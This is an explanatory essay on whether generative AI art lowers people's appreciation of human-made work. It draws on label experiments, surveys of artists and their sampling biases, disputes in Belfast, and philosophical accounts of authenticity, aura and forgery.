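# AI-assisted art and the appreciation of human creativity

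## What creative professionals fear

Generative AI is software that is trained on very many existing works and produces images, text or music from a written prompt. Image generators came into wide use in 2022, and the public argument over them started the same year, when Jason Allen won a first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he generated with Midjourney. Since then, many illustrators, designers, writers and musicians have come to fear that people surrounded by AI pictures and songs will care less about human creativity and will doubt whether a person made a given work.

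The people who voice this fear often worry about quite different things. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals and invited them to explain their answers. A comic artist thought AI images looked awful and found it demoralising that "there is a segment of the population who seem to not care". An illustrator wrote that people online now look at art less to enjoy it than to work out whether AI made it, and described the "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now". A sculptor records the making of most pieces for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. An art director wrote, "They fired me". But an illustrator and printer said that AI art had only brought in more customers, and that "people do care about handmade things much more than one thinks". These answers illustrate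 the worries well but are a poor guide to how common each one is, because nearly all the respondents dislike generative AI and most came to the survey through social media and the first author's contacts.

Rob Biddulph, a British children's illustrator, has noticed more and more AI posters in shops and cafes. In TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford to…* (October 2026), Biddulph complained of their "soullessness" and found it even sadder that people seem "increasingly happy to settle for that". In 2024, a Chinese digital painter in the long-running study *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) said AI could finish in a minute what took the painter ten days, adding, "I still stubbornly believe my work looks better, but that doesn't matter."

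### Two disputes in Belfast

In December 2025 the Vault artists' collective in Belfast banned AI-generated work from its annual Christmas market, where some 80 artists had stalls. The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025) quotes Jonathan Brennan, a co-organiser, as saying that art made without the hard work and happy accidents is "kind of soulless". Lee Boyd, the screen printer who thought of the ban, was more concerned with income. "A lot of the work for illustrators and graphic designers is just gone," Boyd said, and blamed AI for a fall in most artists' sales. Boyd gave no figures, and print sales can fall for many reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

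A louder row followed in the same city the next summer. Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery, hosted a show by nine recent graduates of Ulster University's master's course in photography from 4 June to 23 July 2026, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026). One graduate, Johnny Sheridan, showed *Galatea*, a series of AI images about a man's failed romance with a robot girlfriend. The title comes from the Pygmalion myth, and the series explores whether AI makes misogyny worse or merely reflects it.

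Photographers and artists, including Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin, replied that AI images do not belong on a photography gallery's walls. Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* records harsher criticism online, with accusations of "AI slop" and demands for the work's removal, an apology and a boycott. Deirdre Robb, the gallery's chief executive, defended the series as satire, and the gallery maintained that it does not exist to show only comfortable work. It then called a public discussion, which Belfast Exposed's *AI, Art & Society* (2026) dates to 30 July, a week after the show had closed. The panel included Robb, two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly and the director of the course from which Sheridan had graduated, but not Austin or Harkin.

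The gallery openly described *Galatea* as AI-based, so the dispute was over what such work is worth and whether it should take up space on a photography gallery's wall. The dispute also drew attention to Sheridan's pictures, which was awkward for the critics. Creative Bloq and Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button* both discussed them, but neither discussed the photographs by the other eight graduates.

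Sheridan's defence was the one in Digital Camera World's title. The article's writer, a photographer who wants generative AI to disappear, agreed that going back and forth with the software until it renders an idea is a form of creativity. That may be so, but it does not change which kind of work *Galatea* is. An AI-generated work is one whose visible or audible form came mainly from generative AI, however long the person spent on the prompts. In an AI-assisted work, a person makes the work and uses generative AI for part of the idea or the execution, as when an illustrator draws a gull and has Photoshop fill in the sky. A human-made work is one whose form a person produced without generative AI.

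The boundary of AI-assisted art is unclear. One 3D artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues does not use image generators but has to work from generated pictures that clients send. Under a strict reading of the definition, that artist's work is also AI-assisted. The degree of AI involvement also seems to matter to audiences. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychological research, cites a study in which people found work less deep, authentic and attractive, but more original, when researchers attributed a larger share of it to AI.

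### Four claims inside one fear

The worries come apart into four claims about cause and effect:

1. People value a work less when they believe that AI made it or helped to make it.
2. People value human-made work less because AI-generated work exists.
3. People can no longer tell who made a work, or no longer trust what its maker says.
4. Attention and money move away from human makers.

Any one of these could be true while the other three are false. For example, an illustrator might draw seabirds and sell the prints for £40 each from a market stall and an online shop.

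Suppose shoppers like a print of a gannet but lose interest on hearing that a generator produced it, and would now pay only £15 for it. They still admire and buy another illustrator's drawings as before, because they can watch the illustrator draw by hand at the stall. The only thing that has gone wrong here is that people value a work less when they believe AI made it. That is rather good news for this illustrator, but bad news for the colleague at the next stall who uses AI for the backgrounds and admits it.

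Human art could also lose standing without losing sales. Suppose shoppers like AI-generated prints of gannets and always know which prints are AI-generated. After a few years of scrolling past thousands of flawless seabirds, they find the hand-drawn print ordinary. They still buy it because they need a present and £40 seems fair, but they no longer think drawing a gannet is much of an achievement.

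Doubt about whether a person made a work could also spread without hurting sales. An illustrator's customers might ask at every sale whether a person really drew the print, and no answer would settle it. If they didn't mind either way, they would like the print as much as ever and pay full price. But the illustrator would lose credit for the drawing, which may hurt a good deal.

Artists can also lose income without losing esteem. Shoppers may think as highly of an artist's seabird prints as they always did, trust that a person drew them, and have no objection to AI-generated ones, which are free. A cafe that used to order six prints a year may now make its own posters, and an online shop's search page may list forty AI seabirds above the first drawn one. The artist is then in roughly the same position as the Chinese painter, who made the better picture but gained no advantage from it.

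In practice the four probably interact, and the interaction between doubt and the value of AI work is worth a small sum. Say a buyer would pay £40 for a hand-drawn print and £15 for the same print from a generator, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the illustrator is fibbing. A buyer who simply averages the two will offer 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = £30. If the buyer would pay £40 for either print, the doubt costs nothing. So suspicion does most of its financial damage where people mark AI work down, and every success in persuading the public to scorn AI art raises the price of a false accusation. (Real buyers may not average at all. A suspicious one may just walk off.)

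The claims can also conflict. If people think less of AI pictures, they may think more of drawn ones by comparison, as the printer with the extra customers reported.

### The separate objection to training

Many artists also complain that companies trained the software on their work without asking or paying. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025) describes an open letter from early 2025 that called on the auction house Christie's to cancel a sale of AI art. The signatories argued that many of the works relied on models whose developers had no licence for the copyrighted material in the training data. One respondent to Jiang and colleagues had experimented with Midjourney but stopped using it after learning where its pictures came from. A study of queer artists who refuse the technology takes its title, *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*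 (2026), from an artist's own words.

This complaint doesn't depend on any of the four claims. A company could have copied the seabird drawings without permission even if the prints sell better than ever at £80. Conversely, a developer could license every training picture and pay well for it, and the cafe would still make its own posters. Complaints about working conditions don't depend on the four claims either. A participant in the study of queer artists expected managers to turn a week's job into a two-day job because the software is supposed to be faster, and that would be a grievance even if the public adored illustrators.

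Creative Bloq's Tom May thinks the main objection in the Belfast gallery dispute was to training AI without permission or payment. He notes that at least four other recent exhibitions used AI prominently without a comparable backlash, including Refik Anadol's installation at the Guggenheim Bilbao, for which Anadol's studio compiled its own 35 million architectural images. The comparison gives May's view only weak support, because the two shows differed in other ways that might explain the calm in Bilbao. Anadol filled a hall with moving projections, whereas Sheridan hung finished still images in a gallery for photographers, who had the most reason to mind.

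The two kinds of objection overlap. Matt McQuillan, a shopper at the Vault market, told AFP that AI art is "akin to stealing artists' work". Someone who believes that may well rate a picture lower after learning that AI made it, for reasons that have little to do with how it looks.

### How an experiment isolates the label

To find out whether believing that AI made a work lowers its value to people, researchers run label studies, in which they show people the same work with different statements about who made it. Comparing ratings of AI pictures with ratings of paintings would not isolate the effect of that belief, because the pictures also differ in subject, colour, finish and many other ways. If people are randomly assigned a statement, the only systematic difference between the groups is what they believe about the maker. The drop in ratings under the AI statement is the AI label penalty.

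In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022) showed participants the same AI-generated audiovisual piece, telling half that the artist was human and the other half the truth. Those told that AI had made it thought the work poorer, its maker less sensitive, and the piece less able to stir their emotions. A second experiment with a piece of music gave the same result. *Humans versus AI* summarises an experiment in which Chiarella and colleagues showed people two abstract paintings, both by humans, and randomly labelled one "human-created" and the other "AI-created". People tended to prefer the one labelled as human. It is hard to attribute this bias to a visible flaw in AI work, since it appeared with human paintings as well as with an AI piece.

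Researchers usually report the size of such a gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical rating lies from the average). Imagine that 200 people rate the gannet print from 1 to 7. The hundred who read that an artist drew it give it 4.9 on average, and the hundred who read that AI made it give it 4.3. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in both groups, then

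d = (4.9 − 4.3) / 1.5 = 0.4.

Cohen's d divides the gap between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, so results from different scales can be compared. A gap of 10 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 is a d of 0.4. The division also accounts for how much people disagree anyway. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random person from the human-label group gives a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though he meant it only for cases where nothing better is available. A d for ratings can't be converted into pounds. People may rate a print 0.4 standard deviations lower and still pay full price, or rate it just as highly and pay less.

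The design of the experiment affects how to interpret the ratings. Agudo and colleagues told each person only one story about the maker, so nobody had a reason to think about the alternative. When people see a "human" painting next to an "AI" painting, the label is the obvious thing to judge by, and some will guess what the researchers are testing. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people rated human creativity more highly when images labelled human-made were set against images labelled AI-made. The gap between two pictures shown together may therefore combine a higher rating for the human work with a lower rating for the AI work. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing the print to another group without a label. If that group gives the gannet 4.6, halfway between the two labelled ratings, each label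 accounts for half of the 0.6 gap.

When the same people rate both pictures, some researchers calculate the effect size, d, by dividing the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. This is often smaller than the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, because a generous rater is generous to both pictures. If it is 0.95, a 0.6-point difference gives a d of 0.63 instead of 0.4, and a careless reader will conclude that the label mattered more.

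Side-by-side ratings alone are not enough to test the claim that AI art lowers people's opinion of human art. Some people have to judge the gannet after looking at AI pictures, and others have to judge it without having seen any. Both situations occur outside the laboratory. A shopper at the Vault market sees only work by people, while a shopper in an online print shop scrolls through both kinds, often without any label.

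## What surveys of artists and designers show

Label studies test people who look at art, while most of the evidence about people who make it comes from surveys. The share of creative professionals who use AI in their work varies from 15% to 94% depending on the survey, and their attitudes toward it range from almost universal dislike to near enthusiasm.

### A survey of 378 visual artists

The most hostile answers come from the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. The first author, a computing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a professional illustrator, recruited 35 of them by distributing flyers at an artists' convention and asking trusted artists to pass the survey on. The other 343 came through social media and had to show that they were professionals, for example with a portfolio, before receiving a personal link. Respondents were not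 paid. Three quarters made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. About 85% never used it in their work, even for text. But 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and only 6% never did.

About 80% of respondents felt they were competing with AI, 75% said it had made their job or client base less secure, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. But only 54% said it had lowered their income, while 43% gave a neutral answer. So roughly a third of these artists seem to have lost opportunities but not yet income.

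Of the 378 respondents, 17% felt positive about the future of their career and 61% felt negative. The optimists typically gave one of three reasons. Some thought customers still appreciated human-made art or were coming to appreciate it again, some expected AI's effect on their field to pass, and others thought they could adapt. The researchers did not publish a count for each reason, but since only about 64 people were optimistic, those who cited customers' appreciation may number only a couple of dozen.

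The researchers warn that they presented the survey as a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong complaints. The sample is also unusual in that about two thirds of those who answered a question about LGBTQ+ identity (243 of 367) said they were LGBTQ+, a far higher share than among American adults, evidently because the invitations spread through particular social circles.

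### Larger samples and milder answers

In 2025, the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a nonprofit at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed over 2,000 arts and design graduates of more than 100 American colleges. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*, 90% were sceptical about AI-generated output, but about half already used AI professionally.

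"Sceptical" here covered worries about copyright, privacy and the environment, so a graduate who admires AI images but worries about their electricity use could count as a sceptic. SNAAP also made a short film from the project, in which one artist recalls a client asking her to redo an AI-generated image in her own style. Another recalls being told to "get over it" after voicing doubts about the technology.

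This mix of use and distrust also appears in British surveys. May (2026), in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, describes a tired and anxious profession that uses AI tools it does not trust. DIGIT Lab, a University of Exeter research centre funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation, commissioned a survey of 500 creative professionals. Its press release, *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), reports that 94% use AI somewhere in their process and 42% rely on it daily, but only 11% think its output counts as true creativity. The release does not explain how the centre found the respondents.

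The best-known figure from this survey, that 78% of creatives believe AI makes creative work feel "soulless", does not match the question respondents answered. According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, the survey asked whether AI-generated work "often feels homogenised" and is "less likely to connect with audiences" than human work. This combines two claims, so an illustrator who thinks AI pictures all look alike but that audiences love them has no good way to answer. The question also mentions only faults, which encourages agreement. DIGIT Lab wrote in its first release that 81% of designers think AI "dulls" creativity, but its *'Human Imagination Won't Survive on Autopilot,' Warn Digital Innovation Experts* (2026) reports that the same 81% think AI "homogenises" it, which is a different complaint.

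The designers' figures have another problem. Only 52% of designers use AI, against 94% of the whole sample. Even if every other respondent used it, designers could make up at most an eighth of the sample, because 0.125 × 52% + 0.875 × 100% = 94%. The headline about four in five designers would then rest on about 60 people. (If the two percentages come from different questions, this sum doesn't hold, but then they shouldn't stand side by side either.)

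D&AD (2026), the British body that runs a well-known set of design and advertising awards, surveyed 197 founders, creative directors, producers, lecturers and other creative leaders. Shutterstock Studios, the production arm of the stock-image company, sponsored the survey. These leaders worry about training because AI now does the repetitive work on which juniors used to learn, and entry-level jobs are disappearing.

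D&AD also found that 70% of agencies had not changed what they charge, although AI had made the work faster, and it concludes that the gain has gone to clients. That conclusion holds if agencies bill by the hour, but an agency that charges the same fee for a campaign and finishes it in half the time keeps the gain.

The friendliest answers come from Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026). Adobe, which sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, surveyed nearly 2,000 professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Two Adobe researchers designed the questions, and an outside firm did the fieldwork. Adobe then sorted respondents into four groups by their attitudes and use:

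- AI Champions (25%), of whom 85% are excited about AI
- Enthusiastic Converts (24%), experienced users of whom 58% are excited
- the Pragmatic Middle (41%), who are mostly open to AI but unconvinced
- Deliberate Skeptics (10%), who rarely use it

Adobe calls the middle group "the undecided majority", though at 41% it is not a majority. The 86% who say AI has been positive for their work are 86% of this group, not of everyone surveyed.

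The four labels also understate opposition. About a fifth of the Pragmatic Middle are neither excited nor mostly open, so they must be sceptical or opposed. Across all four groups, roughly 46% are excited, 33% are mostly open and 20% are sceptical or opposed. That 20% is twice the share in the Deliberate Skeptics group, though still far below 99%.

### Why the results lie so far apart

The share of respondents who use AI depends heavily on how a survey recruits them. A British project led by Queen Mary University of London worked with unions and freelancer associations to survey 335 creative workers in 2024, according to the university's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. *Use of GenAI*, from the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration, reports that only 31% had used any form of AI in their work. DIGIT Lab's figure of 94% also comes from Britain. The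 surveys' different dates may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

| Survey | Who answered | How the organisers reached them | Use AI in their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly in the US | Convention, personal contacts, social media | 15% |
| Queen Mary University of London | 335 UK creative workers | Unions and freelancer associations | 31% |
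| SNAAP, reported by Hyperallergic | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates | Alumni of more than 100 colleges | About half |
| Adobe | Nearly 2,000 creatives in the US, UK and Japan | Outside fieldwork firm | 83% of those who brainstorm use it for that |
| DIGIT Lab | 500 UK creative professionals | Not stated in the press release | 94% |

Self-selection means that people choose whether to answer a survey, and those with strong feelings are more likely to do so. Suppose 1,000 illustrators see a link to a survey and half of them dislike AI. If 50 of those who dislike AI answer but only 10 of the others do, the survey will show that 83% of illustrators dislike AI. A bigger sample of 600 answers gathered in the same way would give the same 83%.

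But this kind of self-selection cannot explain the whole gap between Jiang and colleagues' survey and Adobe's. In Adobe's survey, 25% of illustrators and artists were sceptical of AI or against it. If that were the true share, people who dislike AI would have to be about 300 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce a figure of 99%. No difference in eagerness is that large. More likely, an invitation that passes from artist to artist mostly reaches people who share a view and who may lose friends or clients by abandoning it. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that getting caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field.

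The surveys' questions also differ. Someone can dislike generative AI and still be "mostly open" to using it. Adobe asked about AI in tasks such as finding references and organising files, whereas many artists object mainly to image generators. In *ORIBA* (2025), a study of a role-playing chatbot for artists who invent their own characters, participants gave AI dialogue systems an average attitude score of 4.07 and AI image generation 3.07. Their scores for image generation also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.41 against 0.61 for dialogue systems. A question about "AI" in general therefore mixes attitudes to both kinds of tool.

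Artists' use of AI also depends on who they work for. About a third of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues worked for bosses or clients who encouraged AI, a third for people who discouraged it and a third for people who did neither. Those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or people who dealt with clients directly. Those under pressure to use it tended to have formal jobs, often in companies that expected it to save time. One illustrator worked both for publishers who forbade AI and for advertisers who increasingly used it. So a survey with many agency staff will find more use than a survey of people who sell prints at conventions, even if the two groups dislike AI equally. The position of D&AD's creative leaders differs even more from that of freelancers, since agency leaders often decide whether to commission an illustrator at all.

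Survey sponsors can also have a stake in the results. Adobe profits when artists adopt AI, and its report describes the Pragmatic Middle as "still reachable", as a sales team might describe customers. Adobe also screened out anyone who was not at all familiar with AI. By 2026 that probably excluded few professionals, but those it excluded were surely not heavy users. DIGIT Lab has a smaller interest in the opposite direction, because its release announces a forthcoming book on creativity in the age of AI. Unions also campaign for their members. Jiang and colleagues disclose their own ties to artists and end by urging other researchers to take seriously the wish not to use AI.

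Adobe's interest in the results doesn't make them false, and it published several findings that cut against that interest, which deserve extra trust. Even in the Pragmatic Middle, 92% think nobody should train AI on artists' work without consent. Illustrators were less excited about AI than graphic designers, photographers or video professionals. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports a similar pattern in the SNAAP project, where illustrators and other visual artists were warier than the rest. Because the surveys lean in opposite directions, the finding that illustrators are the most wary is probably sound.

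The surveys above can't show what share of artists dislike AI, but putting the same questions to a nationally representative sample could. In late 2024, the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago ran a survey designed to reach such a sample of American artists, as described in *National Survey of Artists reveals full extent of America's creative workforce*, from NADAC, a national archive of arts data.

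### How attitudes changed

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey with 459 complete responses from people who called themselves artists or worked in the arts. About half came through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, artist groups and personal contacts, and the rest came from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Some 62% agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers, and 45% agreed that the models were a positive development for art.

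Artists may well have soured on AI since 2023, but comparing the 45% in Lovato and colleagues' survey with the 99% who disliked AI less than three years later can't show it. The two surveys asked different questions, and Lovato and colleagues recruited over half their respondents from a commercial panel rather than through a link passed between friends.

Lovato and colleagues found that 22% of their sample both welcomed the technology and saw it as a threat, which is about half of those who welcomed it. Artists aged 18 to 29 were more likely than others to see a threat. Similarly, a 2026 Adobe survey found that 39% of American creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. Young artists grew up with digital tools, but they are also the ones applying for junior jobs, which may explain their concern.

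In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked changes in the attitudes of 17 Chinese digital painters by interviewing them every year from 2021 to 2025. They recruited the painters through social media, used the same interview guide each time and paid them for each interview. Eleven painters were professionals in game studios, publishing houses or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Fourteen were still available in the last year.

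In 2021 most of the painters were curious about AI image tools. One played with a tool "for fun" and thought of it as a toy. By 2022 AI pictures had spread across Chinese social media, and the painters were offended. They called the pictures garbage and worthless collages, and one felt that calling the pictures creative insulted "years of training".

Over the next two years, several artists started using the tools they had scorned. They generated references, backgrounds and rough drafts to show clients, but did the final drawing and corrections themselves. The painter who needed ten days for what AI did in a minute first felt pressured to use it in 2022, when colleagues kept posting AI drafts in the group chat, and had given in by 2024. Some clients accepted AI before the studios did. One painter's client casually asked whether the team used AI for sketches, as if it were already standard,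 while the team was still arguing about it.

The painters' mood worsened again in 2025. Six of the 14 remaining painters found AI art monotonous, and five reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. An illustrator who had once drawn one concept picture a week was producing three or four a day for about the same money, and clients asked for more revisions because the work was now fast. Four painters described communities splitting over AI. One had muted several group chats because half the messages were from people showing off AI pictures and the other half from people raging against them.

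This history makes it harder to interpret any single survey. By 2024 a painter in this study might have used AI every week and still thought little of what it made. Adobe would have correctly recorded a regular user, and Jiang and colleagues would have correctly recorded someone who dislikes AI. The study is also limited, because seventeen people from one country cannot represent a profession, and those who agreed in 2021 to talk about AI every year for five years were presumably more interested in it than most.

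### Income, appreciation and authenticity

Surveys of artists give their strongest evidence on the claim that money is moving away from human makers. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, found in 2026 that almost half of the illustrators it surveyed had lost work to generative AI (Ocula, *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators*, 2026). *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, gives the figure as 46%, up from less than 40% in 2025.

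Illustrators usually know when a commission has been cancelled, but it is harder for them to know why. Clients may blame AI when they have run short of money, or blame the budget when they have switched to AI. Illustrators also never hear about jobs that clients gave to a generator without asking anyone for a quote. Self-reports may therefore count too many losses or too few. Even when they are accurate for illustrators, they can be misleading about artists in general. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, reports that national data show little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings.

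Participants in a Queen Mary University of London project said that employers now often ask them to review AI-generated work instead of making their own, and that this lowers the financial value of creative work. Freelancers reported lower earnings and less job security. These complaints are about the kind of work on offer and its pay, and they give little evidence of how much people admire human-made art.

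Surveys and interviews about authenticity can record what a work means to its maker, which studies of audiences cannot. One hobbyist painter in the study by Meng and colleagues asked in 2022, "If people can't tell the difference, what does my signature mean anymore?" By 2025 this painter had settled on sketching by hand, letting AI fill in the base colours, then repairing what looks wrong and finishing the details by hand. Another painter uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face, because that would feel like approving someone else's work. Viewers might not notice these rules in the finished pictures, but the painters care about them because following them makes the pictures still feel like their own.

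Artists' views on what other people appreciate are weaker evidence. Of the 500 professionals DIGIT Lab surveyed, 78% agreed that AI work connects less with audiences, but DIGIT Lab did not survey audiences. Professionals may be good judges of this because their living depends on it, but they also have a stake in the answer. The musicians and theatre people in SNAAP's film hope audiences will turn to live performance as one of the few places where they can be sure a human made what they are enjoying. That is a sensible guess, but nobody in the film had measured the market.

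Artists also meet an unrepresentative part of the public, so they can describe their own experience accurately and still be wrong about the public as a whole. An artist who sells at conventions told Jiang and colleagues that most people who buy from independent artists try not to support those who use AI. That may be true of the buyers at the stall, but people who are content with a free AI picture never come to it. The comic artist who finds the public indifferent has probably met those people online.

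*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* surveys Chinese painters on whether AI-assisted works should cost less and whether purely hand-drawn works will gain value. Painters can answer the first question from their own sense of what is fair, but the second requires them to predict what buyers will do, and they have good reason to hope the answer is yes.

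## What authenticity means in art

The Chinese hobbyist's question about what a signature still means if nobody can tell the difference involves two senses of the word "authentic". A signature shows a buyer who made the picture. It also suggests that the picture sincerely expresses the signer, as a letter does when the sender means it. Generative AI can undermine either kind of authenticity, and the resulting complaints are quite different.

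The philosopher Denis Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, gave the two senses of authenticity their usual names, nominal and expressive. Nominal authenticity is the correct identification of an object's origins, authorship or provenance. A painting sold as a Vermeer has it if Vermeer painted it. An object has expressive authenticity when it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society, which is harder to check.

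Authenticity in art can mean correct attribution or personal expression, and a work can have either without the other. A footballer's ghostwritten memoir may express the footballer's beliefs well even though it names the wrong author. An illustrator's fortieth Christmas-card robin is correctly signed but may express little beyond the need to earn a living.

Dutton also pointed out that "authentic" means little unless someone specifies in what respect. A forged Vermeer by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren is a fake Vermeer but an authentic van Meegeren. Dutton advised asking, "Authentic as opposed to what?", which is a good reply to the bare claim that AI art is inauthentic. A picture openly presented as Midjourney's work is an authentic Midjourney picture, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to something else, such as a lack of expressive authenticity.

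In an encyclopedia entry, Alessandro Bertinetto lists six kinds of authenticity in art, one of which is documentary. Expectations of documentary authenticity may explain some of the controversy over *Galatea* in Belfast, since visitors to a photography gallery usually assume that the pictures show something that was once in front of a lens.

### Aura

The German critic Walter Benjamin cared most about the physical original. His 1930s essay on photography and film, *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, argued that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's "unique existence at the place where it happens to be". An old painting, for example, has darkened varnish and has passed from a duke to a dealer to a museum, a history that a poster of it does not share. Benjamin used the word "aura" for what withers when copies multiply.

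Aura is an elusive idea, and Benjamin probably meant it to be. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) takes it to suggest uniqueness, distance and the authority of tradition. The paper follows the scholar Miriam Hansen in treating aura as both a property of an object and a way of experiencing it. In a later essay, Benjamin wrote that to perceive an object's aura is to credit it with the ability to look back at us. If so, a viewer who begins to suspect that no person made a picture could stop perceiving its aura, even though the picture has not changed.

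The theory is too broad to work as an objection to AI in particular. *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), which compares AI pictures of Bible stories with old paintings, notes that a Poussin in London's National Gallery measures 115.7 by 175.3 centimetres and that the painter decides such a size. A generated image has no size until somebody displays it, but neither does a picture that one of the Chinese painters spends ten days drawing on a tablet. Much illustration had no unique physical original long before 2022, and few people minded.

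The one real difference between a poster of a Poussin and a picture generated in his manner is that only the poster copies an actual canvas, which a doubter can go and see. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) argues that AI therefore goes further than the copying that worried Benjamin, because the software can turn out endless variations that all appear authentic.

### Which works a forger can copy

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that copying has different results in different arts. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, illustrate this with a student who paints an exact duplicate of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* and offers it as a Hopper. The duplicate is a forgery. If the same student copies out Ezra Pound's two-line poem "In a Station of the Metro" and offers it as Pound's, it isn't a forgery, because the handwritten copy is still Pound's poem.

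Goodman called painting an autographic art, meaning that even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. Novels and poems are allographic, meaning that any correctly spelled copy is the work, whoever produced it. The distinction does not depend on the number of copies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains, a Rembrandt etching exists in many prints and is still autographic, because only prints from Rembrandt's own plate count as originals.

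Goodman thought that if a "mad computer" had accidentally produced the exact text of *Don Quixote* in 1976, anyone who read the printout would have read *Don Quixote*. Jerrold Levinson disagrees because he thinks a work's identity depends on who made it, so the same words from another source could be a different work with a different meaning. D'Cruz and Magnus think both men are describing something real. Goodman describes the string of words, and Levinson describes the chain of causes leading back to an author. Two comedians who independently write the same one-line joke have written one joke in the first sense and two in the second. A painting can be identified only in the second sense, by its chain of causes.

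Nobody can forge a novel's text by copying it, but texts can be forged in other ways. Van Meegeren didn't copy any particular Vermeer. He painted new pictures and passed them off as Vermeer's, and a poet could do the same to Pound with a new poem. Texts can also be plagiarized in a way that paintings cannot. A student who copies *Nighthawks* and signs the copy with her own name has signed her own painting, but if she copies out a poem by Pound and signs it, she has plagiarized it.

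D'Cruz and Magnus argue that a digital image, like a poem, can have many genuine copies. Each pixel takes one of about 16 million possible colours, and any file with the same pixels in the same places is another genuine copy of the picture. They were not considering AI in 2014, but their argument implies that an illustrator who downloads a generated picture of a gannet and claims to have drawn it has not committed forgery, because there is no original for buyers to confuse it with. The act is closer to plagiarism, since the illustrator takes credit for making something they did not make, though no single author loses the credit.

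### What a perfect fake loses

In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. A leading authority on Dutch painting called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Han van Meegeren had painted it, using badger-hair brushes and lapis lazuli that he crushed himself. He went on to fake more than a dozen Dutch masters, and might have got away with it if one of them had not turned up in Hermann Göring's collection. The Dutch authorities tried him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and when he confessed to forgery, some critics refused to believe him.

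When Han van Meegeren confessed to forging a Vermeer, nothing on the canvas changed, and the writer Arthur Koestler and the philosopher Alfred Lessing both concluded that the picture's aesthetic merit could not have changed either. Koestler considered a work's origin extraneous information, and thought that a buyer who would pay a fortune for an original but has no interest in an indistinguishable reproduction is confused or a snob. Lessing granted that a forgery lacks originality, because van Meegeren borrowed a style that Vermeer had to find, but he considered this a fact about the history of art rather than about the picture's aesthetic merit.

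Goodman replied that learning about a forgery changes how people look. Someone who knows that one of two matching pictures is a copy starts looking for differences and gets better at finding them. The van Meegeren affair supports this fairly well. Dutton suggests in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that each accepted fake made the next one more plausible, because experts were comparing new discoveries with a set of Vermeers that already included van Meegerens. Dutton found some of the later fakes so bad that he wondered how anyone had been fooled. But Goodman's reply works only if there is a difference to find, so it gives no reason to care about the origin of a fake that nobody will ever be able to tell from an original.

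Dutton's own answer does without that assumption. He imagines a listener called Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. A friend then explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers speeded up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm evaporates, though the sound is the same as before, and Dutton thinks that Smith is right. Smith had admired something that a person did with ten fingers, and nobody had done it. (Listeners later had this experience for real. In 2007 admirers of the British pianist Joyce Hatto learned that her celebrated late recordings were other pianists' work, some of it with the tempo altered.)

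Dutton regards every work of art as the end of a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for 300 years. The problem with forgery is therefore "misrepresentation of achievement", and a false name is only the best-known form of it. A musician who promises an improvisation and then plays a carefully prepared piece has misled the audience, even though every note is the musician's own. By contrast, if some decent stanzas attributed to Keats turned out to be Shelley's, we might not have to think very differently about them.

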